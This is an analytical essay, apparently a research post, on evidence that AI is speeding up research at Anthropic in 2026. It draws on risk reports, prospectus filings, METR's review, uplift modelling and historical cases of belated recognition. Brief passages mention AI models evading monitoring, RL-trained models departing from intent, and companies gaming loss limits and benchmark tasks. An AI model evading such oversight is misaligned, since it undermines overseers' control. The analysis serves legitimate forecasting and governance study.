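Anthropic's next risk report, in August, covered its models up to 15 July. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" (quoted in Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR also read a private version, in which the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that a factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

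No measurement of AI progress is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2.00, but a threshold at 2 puts them on opposite sides. The public version was accurate but left out the most useful fact, how close the company was to the threshold. A reader could reasonably have pictured a factor of 1.3.

The judgement was defensible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed what METR calls the early warning threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations lean towards thinking the models had not. METR published the review on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date Anthropic's report covered, so the public would have waited that long to learn of it even if the answer had been a clear yes.

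### Three versions of a prospectus

Anthropic was meanwhile preparing to sell shares on the stock market, which in the United States requires a prospectus describing the risks to investors. Zinner compared the three versions. In the first, of 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might recognise a significant acceleration only after it had happened. In *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November, the company acknowledged that it had "in the past not identified" such an acceleration until afterwards. It also disclosed that internal estimates and expectations for future models "indicate that we may imminently meet" the policy's definition, a sentence Rijo (2026) quotes in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

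In the second amendment, on 10 November, Anthropic said it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, and explicitly not on what it had observed from current ones. It removed the earlier statement that no current model exceeded the threshold, but kept the admission about the past. Institutions rarely admit in writing that they detected a change late, although Anthropic did not give the date of the acceleration or the length of the delay.

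One day earlier, Anthropic had published the system card (a developer's account of how it tested a model) for Claude Mythos 5.2. It wrote there that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible, since one is about a single model and the other about where the company's research is heading. But someone who read only the system card would have misunderstood Anthropic's position. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page, so the news first appeared among the risk factors for investors.

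Deciding by expectation has an advantage, because Anthropic acknowledges in the filing that it relies largely on "lagging indicators". Research is already months old when its effects show up in benchmark scores. But nobody can check the decision later, because Anthropic did not name the future models, the size of the acceleration it expects from them or a date. The CIA's forecast of a Soviet bomb in 1953 was badly wrong, but it was specific enough for everyone to see the error. If Anthropic's progress slows next year, outsiders will not be able to tell whether the determination of November 2026 was a false alarm.

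Once the threshold is met, Anthropic's main plan is to reach a state its policy calls "eyes on everything", in which the company records critical development activity and uses AI to search the records for security threats and for worrying behavior by employees or AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of whether its models are safe, and risk reports with external review. The policy includes more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". On 10 November, Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications".

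### Eleven weeks inside the company

The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published between the two amendments. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They saw benchmark scores for models that Anthropic had never released. They did not ask to try those models, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests (Brinsa). Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though it accepts free use of the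 companies' models.

METR's main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index. METR compared the index's growth since October 2025 with its growth from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other reasonable choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
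| AECI, with models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement, for well-specified tasks | about 2; neither 1.3 nor 3 would surprise it |

Taken at face value, the first interval implies a roughly 40% chance that the true factor exceeds two. The interval covers only the noise in the data, and the choice of method affects the estimate at least as much.

METR gives two possible explanations for the drop to 1.4. Anthropic's scores before October 2025 may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was and 1.4 the better guide. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does, which would distort the comparison and make 1.9 the better guide.

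Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that one can argue from public models alone for a single jump at Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged trend, but thinks this no longer fits when unreleased internal models are included. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Estimates of the speed-up also rose as new models arrived. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, in late September, gave a figure of 1.5 or more, a later card for a Haiku model gave about 1.7, and METR's figure with the newest internal models was 1.9. Outsiders who plot only released models therefore have a late and incomplete record.

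The material METR could not publish is probably more important than the table. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redactions include METR's analysis of what might slow progress, forecasts of how future models will score, and METR's reasons for crediting AI with the acceleration. Anthropic said it aimed to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them. It also cautions that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, so that evidence is not necessarily conclusive.

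Anthropic had incentives both to conclude that it had met the threshold and to conclude that it had not. Fast progress appeals to investors, and it also supported the 12 September call by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for the industry to slow down. But meeting the threshold brings obligations and unwelcome attention. It is hard to say which incentives would have had more influence on the determination. METR had sole control of its own conclusions.

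### Did AI cause it, or did the speed-up of 2024 arrive late?

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On the main AECI estimate, the pace is 1.9 times the old one. AI's share of that 0.9 increase would be 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. That is enough under the policy, which only requires AI to explain a substantial part of a doubling.

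If nostalgebraist is right that the 2024 speed-up was mostly OpenAI's, Anthropic's break could simply be the same speed-up a year later, as Anthropic learned to do what OpenAI already could.

By a rough estimate, catching up with OpenAI could explain more than half of Anthropic's acceleration. In December 2024 OpenAI's o1 led the best Claude model by eight points on the public index. If a gap of that size lasted until October 2025 and Anthropic then closed it within a year, that would add eight points to the year's growth. Speeding up by a factor of 1.9 from Anthropic's old pace of about 15.5 points a year adds about 14 points. The estimate assumes that points on the two indices are worth about the same, which is doubtful.

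Several facts fit this reading. The factor falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included, and the public index still shows a straight line since September 2024. METR thinks causes other than AI influenced the acceleration of late 2025. In August, Anthropic was fairly confident of this too, though it added that its models had been a key factor in sustaining the faster trend.

Other facts fit the late-arrival explanation badly. Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, eight months before its trend steepened. Its earlier pace of 15.5 points a year also looks more like the industry's pace after the 2024 break (14) than before it (6), although the different scales make this weak evidence. And a company that is catching up should slow down as the gap closes, but the estimates at Anthropic rose during the autumn. Late arrival therefore seems to explain the start of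 the acceleration well but its persistence poorly, which is close to METR's own view.

METR has published little evidence that AI caused the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. This is useful because an outsider would suspect compute first, given that Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on it under short-term contracts that weighed on its third-quarter results. But ruling out compute does not show that AI was the cause. METR calls its 80% figure substantially uncertain, and EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR cited no decisive evidence.

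### From doubled progress to a tenfold uplift

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) set out the arithmetic on 6 November in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, which estimates *uplift*, the factor by which AI tools multiply a researcher's useful output. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the unredacted version.

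The calculation starts from *effective compute*, a measure of capability that counts better methods as if they were extra hardware. It is the product of the compute $C$ that goes into training and a multiplier $M$ for all the improvements in algorithms. Growth rates of a product add up:

$$g_E = g_M + g_C$$

If compute grows as before and total progress doubles, the multiplier has to supply all of the extra growth. Let $s$ be the share of the old progress that came from better methods. The multiplier must then grow faster by a factor of

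$$r = 1 + \frac{1}{s}$$

The figure is 3 if better methods accounted for half of the earlier progress and 2.5 if they accounted for two thirds. Cotra gives a range of 2.5 to 3, but widens it to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

The next step goes from methods to people. Researchers find improvements by running experiments, and experiments need compute. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally, in a standard form that economists call Cobb–Douglas:

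$$\text{pace of improvement} \propto \sqrt{\text{labour} \times \text{experimental compute}}$$

With the same experimental compute, doubling the pace takes a fourfold uplift in labour, and tripling it takes a ninefold one.

Finally, good ideas run out sooner when researchers find them sooner. Hiring and growth in compute used to offset this, but people still join at about the old rate, so the uplift has to keep rising just to maintain the new pace. Cotra does not calculate this effect exactly and settles on a required uplift of about 10. An invented example gives the same order of magnitude. Suppose better methods used to triple effective compute every year and have now improved 2.5 times as fast for six months. The multiplier on effective compute from better methods is then about 2.3 times higher than it would have been. If further improvement takes 25% more research effort each time the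 multiplier doubles, the required uplift rises from 6 to about 11. If it takes 50% more, the required uplift rises to about 16.

Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside. Having ten times the staff would help less, because people get in one another's way. Anthropic staff informally reported an uplift of about 12 from internal models, which Cotra finds a surprisingly good match with the modelled figure. But this agreement is weak support, because the modelling is very rough and the staff figure comes from self-reports of the kind METR had criticised in the spring.

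The result depends most on the size of the speed-up. The next table repeats the same steps for the range of AECI estimates, without the allowance for ideas running out. It uses METR's figure of 80% for AI's share of each acceleration, and a range of half to two thirds for the share of the old progress that came from better methods.

| Overall speed-up | Speed-up due to AI alone | Uplift required |
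|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.08 | about 1.3 |
| 1.4 | 1.32 | 2.2 to 2.7 |
| 1.9 | 1.72 | 4.3 to 6.0 |
| 2.9 | 2.52 | 11 to 16 |

The measurements are thus compatible with tools that make researchers a third more productive and with tools that make them sixteen times as productive. The uplift needed to speed up the discovery of methods by a factor of 2.5 also depends on the weight of labour in research input. It is only 4 if labour counts for two thirds instead of half, and almost 16 if labour counts for one third.

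The calculation also assumes the Cobb–Douglas form, in which enough labour can always make up for scarce compute. If labour is a weaker substitute, the pace of research has a ceiling. For example, if the pace follows the harmonic mean of labour and compute, even an infinite uplift in labour only doubles it, which falls short of the 2.5-fold pace that Cotra needs. The rest must then have come from more experimental compute, from AI systems that choose better experiments and waste fewer of them, or from causes unrelated to AI. A tight compute bottleneck is therefore hard to reconcile with METR's attribution.

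An uplift of 10 by November would also mean a sixfold rise in about half a year from the 1.6 that Todd cited in the spring. By Cotra's steps, an uplift of 1.6 speeds up overall progress by 13 to 18%, close to Todd's own figure. Either the tools improved extremely fast, the spring figure was too low, or 10 is too high. The middle row for 1.9, with an uplift of 4 to 6, requires a smaller rise and seems the safer reading of the public evidence.

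Cotra's larger concern is that faster researchers build better tools, which speed them up again. A naive extrapolation, in her words, "implies superintelligence within a year". METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the coming year, but its analysis of possible obstacles is redacted. Four days before Anthropic's determination, Cotra concluded that the company had already crossed its threshold.

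### How little people had expected

The acceleration surprised many of the people best placed to see it. Mowshowitz writes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who helped Cotra with the modelling, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial one. METR's finding is somewhat more credible because its staff reached it despite having expected otherwise.

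Earlier evidence had met with disbelief. *wunan's shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, relayed a thread about a system card in which heavy users of Claude at Anthropic had reported a median uplift of 2 and a mean above 3. One reaction there was "I basically just don't believe it", citing METR's trial of programmers. This was a sound reason to doubt the quality of the evidence, but unreliable self-reports don't show that the uplift is small, and a reader who discards them needs another way to measure it.

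Alarming interpretations had also gone too far. After Mythos Preview, *Over eight months of progress in two* converted the model's jump on the index into a time horizon of 87 hours, more than twice the 40 hours Todd expected. Within days, Claude Opus 4.7 landed back on the old trend. Anyone who saw this happen in April had some reason to discount the next steep rise.

How much a sceptic should update on METR's finding depends on which error bars they believe. Suppose the sceptic expected a factor of 1.2 and gave a doubling a 5% chance. On the published interval of 1.5 to 2.8, an estimate of 1.9 is over a thousand times more likely under a doubling than under 1.2, which would settle the matter. But if the real uncertainty is the range across METR's analysis choices, 1.1 to 2.9, the estimate is only about 4 times more likely under a doubling, and the sceptic's probability of a doubling rises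 to 17%. METR's staff had the redacted evidence to help them choose between the two ranges. Mowshowitz, who was not surprised, had given more weight to what the companies were already saying in public, and argues that people who made large updates in November had misjudged the evidence they had before.

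## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Anthropic made its determination about 13 months after its progress sped up, close to the middle of the delays in these cases. The table uses the best-supported starting date for each change, though several of those dates could be disputed.

| Case | Change began | First to hold the signal | Belief that explained it away | What forced recognition | Delay | Cost |
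|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet atomic test | 29 August 1949 | US air force | No bomb before 1953; perhaps a reactor accident | Isotopes in the debris | 3 weeks (first evidence after 5 days) | Little |
| Yom Kippur War | 1972, when Sadat chose a limited war | Israeli military intelligence | Egypt would wait for aircraft; its troops were on exercise | A spy's warning | About a year | Reserves not ready when the attack came |
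| Ozone hole | About 1975 | British Antarctic Survey | October readings were unreliable | A second instrument and a long record | About 10 years | Possibly later limits on CFCs |
| Swine flu | No change (false alarm) | Army doctors and the CDC | None; memories of 1918 made the signal look stronger | No spread, and harm from the vaccine | 9 months to withdraw the alarm | Roughly 200 to 400 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome |
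| Financial crisis | August 2007 | The Fed's trading desk | Subprime was a contained problem | Lehman's failure and its aftermath | 14 months | No rate cut from May to September 2008 |
| COVID-19 in Wuhan | December 2019 | Hospital doctors | The market was the source | Spread beyond the market and abroad | 5 weeks | In one model, two-thirds of infections for a single week's delay |
| COVID-19 in the US | Late January or early February 2020 | Seattle Flu Study, in untested swabs | Only travellers had it | Positive tests in non-travellers | 3 to 5 weeks | About 109,000 infections by 12 March, nearly all unconfirmed |
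| Hamas attack | April 2022 | Unit 8200 | Hamas was deterred and its plan unrealistic | The attack itself | 18 months | About 1,200 killed, 251 abducted |
| AI trend break | April or September 2024 | Nobody; the indices did not exist | Too few models to tell | New indices | 15 to 20 months | Unknown |
| Anthropic's acceleration | About October 2025 | Anthropic | No model could replace a researcher | Overall pace and expected models | 13 months | Unknown |
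| OpenAI's pretraining loss | About February 2026 | OpenAI | None known | OpenAI's own publication | 9 months for outsiders | Unknown |

The losses are mostly upper limits on the harm caused by delay, since nobody knows how much earlier recognition would have prevented. The delays also have to be judged against the speed of the change. The five-week delay in Wuhan was much shorter than the ten-year delay at Halley, but infections doubled about seven times in those five weeks.

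### Signals lost in noise

On 7 December 1941 Japan attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor in Hawaii and killed 2,400 Americans. The historian Roberta Wohlstetter published the classic study of the surprise in 1962. According to the summary in *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski, 2009), the United States had the relevant materials but also "a plethora of irrelevant ones", and analysts scattered among the military services could not pick out the faint signals. Some messages that later looked like unmistakable warnings were ambiguous at the time, and a few were inconsistent with an attack on Hawaii. *A Slow Pearl Harbor* (Washington Examiner, 2005) says that American leaders did expect Japan to attack, but in places such as Manila and Guam.

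"Noise" here covers two different problems. Random scatter averages out, so Page's test can still detect a change given more observations. Evidence that fits a rival explanation equally well, as troop movements can fit a military exercise, can't show which explanation is right however much of it accumulates, so Lorden's formula gives an infinite detection delay.

Random scatter in the data explains much of the delay in recognising the ozone hole and the 2024 break in the AI trend, when METR had only about six models to judge from. It is a poor explanation for October 1973, when the deployments were larger than any before. It doesn't explain the wait for OpenAI's loss figures, because outsiders had no figures to interpret.

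Far more of the cases in the table involve a rival explanation for the evidence, which also helps to explain why the Soviet test was different. Louis Johnson's suspicion of a reactor accident was reasonable, but chemists could test it within days by comparing isotopes. Testing the idea that Halley's instrument was faulty meant shipping another one to Antarctica. In 1973 the test would have been easy, since Zeira only had to switch on the listening devices. The lesson is more about finding an observation that can distinguish the reassuring explanation from the alarming one than about filtering.

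Northridge's *Pearl Harbor*, an article for the CIA, differs from Wohlstetter's account by emphasising national stereotypes and wishful thinking. The two accounts are compatible, because wishful thinking is a common reason for choosing one explanation of ambiguous evidence over another. In his foreword to Wohlstetter's book, excerpted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018), the economist Thomas Schelling called the failure "a supremely ordinary blunder" by a remarkably well-informed government.

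### Getting used to the warning

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart after launch in January 1986 because hot gas escaped through a booster joint that rubber O-rings should have sealed. Engineers had known for years that the rings were eroding. The design allowed for no erosion, but each time they found some, they reviewed it, accepted it and flew again, then judged the next flight against the damage they had just accepted. The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this the *normalisation of deviance*.

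Vaughan, in *System Effects*, describes three patterns that made the erosion look harmless. Signals were mixed, because a clean flight often followed a damaged one, which suggested the latest repair had worked. They were weak when the circumstances seemed too unusual to recur. Eventually they became routine, and engineers took a repeating pattern as proof that the shuttle was behaving as predicted. In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, to a foam strike, after accepting such strikes in the same way for years.

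The space shuttle's safe returns were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. Challenger's last flight followed 24 successful shuttle launches, but a vehicle with a 1 in 25 chance of failing on each flight still has a 38% chance of completing 24 in a row.

The Gaza case fits well with the explanation that people miss a change because they have got used to the warning signs. Hamas rehearsed at the fence until the rehearsals looked ordinary, and officers dismissed the SIM cards because they had seen similar numbers a year earlier. The Fed's optimism after the rescue of Bear Stearns fits in part, since surviving one shock made the system look resilient. In the Wuhan and Soviet test cases, events moved too fast for anyone to get used to the signs. At Halley, the backlog of data helped keep Shanklin from getting used to them.

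AI progress is easy to normalise, because a user who compares each model with its predecessor sees only a series of modest improvements. Comparing models with a fixed baseline, like the one in Anthropic's threshold, guards against this.

### False alarms, divided information and silence

Fear of raising a false alarm is a reason to wait even when the evidence is fairly good. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* models Pearl Harbor this way, as an analyst's choice between alerting a superior now and waiting to learn more. This explanation also fits Israel in 1973, after the alarm in May had made Elazar's case harder to argue, and WHO's emergency committee, which could raise the alarm only by declaring a full emergency. It doesn't fit 1976, when Sencer feared a false alarm less than leaving vaccine unused in a refrigerator. It also doesn't fit the American air force, which examined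 its 112th alert after 111 false ones because an alert led only to laboratory work. The fear seems to depend more on what each alarm commits an institution to than on how often the institution has been wrong.

Divided information is the most obvious problem in Wuhan, where the head of China CDC learned of the outbreak from group chats, and in Gaza, where V's warnings stopped at division level. It also contributed to the ozone delay, because Shanklin's letter reached the wrong part of NASA. But the FOMC's members heard about the funding freeze on the same call and still misjudged it.

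The shuttle is another counterexample, because people throughout NASA knew about the erosion and the foam. Vaughan argues that the cause was *structural secrecy*. Senior reviewers relied on the project engineers' analysis, so each review passed on the engineers' conclusion that the risk was acceptable. NASA's internal safety staff depended on the organisation they oversaw for money and authority, and could not run independent tests. An outside panel was independent but visited too rarely. A company that lets its researchers decide whether their model is dangerous, and then has a board review their summary, would have a similar weakness.

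Incentives to stay silent explain the reporting delay in Wuhan better than anything else in the table. Lamdany and colleagues, quoted in TRANSCEND, also found that IMF staff had little incentive to work across units or raise contrarian views. Such incentives are a bad explanation for the Fed, where members spoke freely in meetings whose transcripts would stay closed for five years, and for Halley, where a discovery could only help the British Antarctic Survey. At OpenAI, the risk of helping competitors is at least a plausible reason for the earlier silence about the loss figures.

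### Experiments on detecting regime shifts

None of these explanations predicts when people will react too slowly and when too fast. Massey and Wu studied this in three experiments with University of Chicago students (*Detecting Regime Shifts*, 2005). A computer draws balls from a bin in which most balls are red. Before each draw, it may switch permanently to a bin in which most are blue. Participants know the mix in both bins and the chance of a switch, so after each ball there is a correct probability that the switch has already happened.

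In the first experiment, 40 people each judged 18 sequences of ten balls. The bins ranged from noisy (60% of one colour) to precise (90%), and the chance of a switch before each draw ranged from 2% to 20%. After a blue ball in the most precise and unstable condition, the correct response was typically to raise the probability that a switch had occurred by 23 points, but people raised it by 12. In the noisiest and most stable condition, they raised it by 2 points instead of 6. The shortfall in points was larger in the unstable condition, as predicted, but it was smaller as a share of the correct response. These medians therefore support the prediction only weakly, and the formal test of it relies on a fitted model.

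The second experiment is more convincing. Massey and Wu chose sequences of six balls so that the correct final answer was nearly the same in nine different conditions. For example, the correct answer might be 50% both after a suggestive run of balls from a noisy, stable source and after an unremarkable run from a precise, unstable one. The 32 participants tended to answer too high in the first situation and too low in the second. Of the 27 comparisons between conditions, 23 went in the predicted direction.

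In the third, 50 people predicted the colour of the next ball. The best strategy was to start predicting blue once a switch was more likely than not. In the most stable and noisy condition, people started predicting blue when the true probability of a switch averaged 11%. In the most unstable and precise condition, they waited until it averaged 90%.

In what Massey and Wu call *system neglect*, people respond to the signal in front of them and pay too little attention to how reliable its source is and how often that source changes. They therefore underreact when the environment is unstable and signals are precise, and overreact when it is stable and signals are noisy. Practice helped only a little. System neglect predicts only how reactions compare across these conditions, and the overall level of reaction depended on the task. People who stated probabilities mostly underreacted, while those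 who had to choose a colour changed their minds 42% more often than the best strategy required.

The overreaction to swine flu fits the pattern, because pandemics are rare and the evidence came from one army base. The Fed in 2007 and most governments in February 2020 do not fit it, because they reacted too little even though they also faced rare changes and imperfect data. A student in the laboratory loses a few cents at most by changing an answer, whereas an institution that changes course has to spend money and may have to admit a mistake. Massey and Wu suggest that switching costs and a stake in the old regime could make people slower to react outside the laboratory.

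AI progress falls near the middle of their range. In the units of Lorden's formula, one ball carries 0.08 units of information from the noisy bins, 0.55 from the middle ones and 1.76 from the precise ones. A two-monthly reading of the AI index in the first section's worked example carried 0.68. If 2024 and 2026 both count as breaks, the chance of a change per two-monthly reading has been about 4% since the start of 2019, or 12% since April 2024. (The second figure is too high, because the count starts at a break.)

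But outsiders and company staff see different data. A single new model is a noisy signal, while a company's own loss curve, measured on the same text for years, is much more precise. System neglect would make outsiders overreact to single releases and staff underreact to their own records. As an example of overreaction, some outsiders turned Claude Mythos Preview's score into an 87-hour time horizon. As an example of underreaction, Anthropic admitted that it had recognised an acceleration only afterwards. Two examples prove little, and unlike the students, nobody in AI knows the true odds of a change.

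### Why such histories can mislead

Most of these cases are well documented because they went badly. Commissions investigate disasters, and they usually find a dominant belief, an ignored junior officer and a report read too late. They rarely investigate institutions where the dominant belief was correct and the dissenting junior officer was wrong. Without those cases, nobody can tell whether groupthink makes failure more likely or is just as common in institutions that don't fail. Even the two comparison cases here, swine flu and the Soviet test, are famous.

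Successes are especially hard to count when early action prevents a crisis, because there is then no crisis to study. Israel's supposed false alarm of May 1973 may have been such a success. Another example would be a supervisor making a bank raise capital in time to prevent a crash.

Knowing the outcome also changes how people see the evidence. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper) reports three experiments on this. In the first, participants read roughly 150 words about an unfamiliar event, such as an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the probabilities of four possible outcomes. Some were also told, often falsely, that one of the four had happened. In one group, participants who were told no outcome gave a British victory a 34% probability, while those told it had happened gave it 57%. Being told an outcome raised the probability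 participants gave it in all 24 comparisons, by 11 points on average, and roughly doubled its odds.

Being told the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. Readers who believed that the British had won gave more weight to a remark that their officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". In the second experiment, Fischhoff told participants the outcome and asked them to answer as if they did not know it, but the bias shrank only slightly, to 9 points. In the third, he asked participants to guess how other students who did not know the outcome had answered, and the guesses were off by about as much.

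Fischhoff later wrote in *Judgment and Decision Making* that Wohlstetter's book had strongly influenced this work. The size of the effect is uncertain. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a record of attempts to repeat the study, lists one success, with 890 participants, and two failures. As a rough correction, a reader who now thinks the evidence of early October 1973 made war 50% likely should perhaps halve the odds, which gives 33%. That probability would still have justified calling up reserves by the standard of comparing costs with losses.

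Some lessons hold despite these objections because they don't depend on how often institutions fail. A device that is off cannot pick up a conversation, and testing only travellers cannot find infections in anyone else. Comparisons within a case are also fairly reliable. V and the lieutenant colonel in the Gaza Division had much of the same evidence at the same time, but only one of them had checked it against Jericho Wall. Lessons about character, such as that leaders should be more open-minded, are the least reliable because investigators assess character after they know the result. Betts's argument that reform cannot eliminate such failures should also be treated with caution, since it too rests mainly on failures.

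### Where AI differs

In AI, the party under observation usually owns the data, and the closest parallel is Wuhan's hospitals. Outsiders can test the models a company releases, but they have no independent source of evidence like the filter paper that caught Soviet fallout over the Pacific. But AI companies are not enemies at war, and some will cooperate, as Anthropic did with METR.

AI tests also saturate, as most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous research had by February 2026. Unemployment and deaths can keep rising for as long as a crisis gets worse, but when a model is already near the maximum score on a test, rapid progress looks like no progress. NASA's ozone software flagged the readings it could not handle, whereas a perfect score on an AI test looks like an ordinary success, with no flag to show that the test has reached its limit.

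A better AI model may also help researchers build the next one sooner, whereas one infection does not normally make the next more contagious, even though epidemics also grow exponentially. As an invented example, suppose that progress jumps to twice its old pace. If it stays there, an institution that takes one year to notice has missed one extra year's worth of progress at the old pace, and one that takes two years has missed two. If the pace instead keeps doubling every year, they have missed 1.9 and 6.7 extra years' worth, so the missed progress grows faster than the delay. An accelerating change also becomes easier to detect, provided that the tests can still measure it. Compute may limit the acceleration, as in the harmonic-mean version of Cotra's calculation.

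Lehman's bankruptcy and the attacks on Israel ended the argument in those cases, but an AI transition might not produce such an event. Wohlstetter later wrote about "slow Pearl Harbors", in which each change looks innocent but the changes add up. The example was Britain in the 1930s, which was reluctant to see that Germany was using arms agreements to slow British rearmament while violating them to speed up its own. After each small step, Wohlstetter wrote, "even hindsight is not very clear" (quoted in the Washington Examiner). People already dispute whether Mythos Preview was a one-off jump or the start of a steeper trend, which looks like the same problem.

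Finally, an AI laboratory can either gain or lose by announcing a transition, as Anthropic could, so neither its announcement nor its silence is easy to interpret. Wuhan's officials, by contrast, could expect only trouble from reporting an outbreak, so a report from them would have been highly credible. The legal setting of Anthropic's determination also creates mixed incentives. Investors can sue a company that leaves a known risk out of its prospectus, which discourages concealment, but a company faces little penalty for listing a risk that never materialises.

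## Indicators that could show an AI capability transition early

An AI company can gain or lose by announcing a transition, so observers need measures that do not depend on its announcements. All the candidate measures have serious weaknesses. Companies see the earliest ones months before anyone else does, while most public measures reflect research that finished long ago. Some measures also stop working just when models improve fastest.

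### Pretraining loss

A company can measure pretraining loss before a model's later training, often months before release. Kaplan calls loss "an excellent research tool" and says it can be used to forecast how strong a model will be. Loss is also less likely to hit a ceiling than a test with a maximum score. But outsiders see it only if the company publishes it, and OpenAI took nine months to reveal the change of February 2026.

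Anthropic's loss curve, published in December, includes unreleased models from August, September and November. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese article about the release by 机器之心, reports that the November model has a much lower loss and clearly higher capability scores than Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. It also reports that, according to Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and often far less. Regulators have used training compute to decide which models to watch, but a rule that starts at 10²⁶ operations would miss those models.

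OpenAI's Pachocki wants to use loss as a brake too. Under this proposal, companies would adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. Kaplan welcomed the idea but named three drawbacks, which 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes:

1. Loss leaves out gains from RL. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but a capability score of 137, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped the weaker model first.
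2. A company can change its training so that the loss looks worse but the model is no weaker. Evading the limit this way would cost almost nothing.
3. A limit on pretraining would push companies towards RL, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. Anthropic has thousands of RL training environments, and it has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents.

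Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example of cheating on such a limit. A model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that, but they might disagree about whether a new way of dividing text into tokens counts as cheating. Larsen and colleagues also expect companies to keep discovering better algorithms while the limit is in force, which would allow very fast progress once it ended. They still favour the proposal, preferably with restrictions on algorithmic research.

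The first drawback Kaplan names applies whether loss is used as an indicator or as a limit. The other two arise because a limit gives companies a reason to distort the figure or work around it. Setting a limit on loss could therefore make one of the best early measures less reliable. Kaplan would also track capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

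### Benchmark indices and time horizons

Capability indices and time horizons include gains from RL and are public. But they come later, because outsiders can't test a model until a company finishes and releases it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that METR has limited capacity, so it may take some time to measure a new model or skip it.

The larger problem in 2026 was a shortage of hard tasks, because METR can estimate a model's horizon only if the model fails some tasks. In January METR (2026) raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but by early March this was already too few. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress if horizons double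 every four months. A measurement this imprecise can't show a change in pace within a few months.

METR could give only a minimum for the next major model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quotes METR's finding of "at least" 16 hours, which was near the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks.

In November Kinniment and colleagues presented METR's updated measurements. The new task set includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Models did worse on tasks that needed judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models have more room to improve on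 such tasks, but people have to grade them, which is slower and more subjective than an automatic check.

A company can also train its model for the test. *How to game the METR plot* points out that descriptions of many METR tasks are public and that a crucial part of the scale relied on only 14 tasks. The company could buy or generate similar training problems and lengthen the model's measured time horizon without making it much better at other work.

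### Code volume

Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day into the company's shared codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Only Anthropic can fully count this code, and the amount changes quickly when researchers get better tools.

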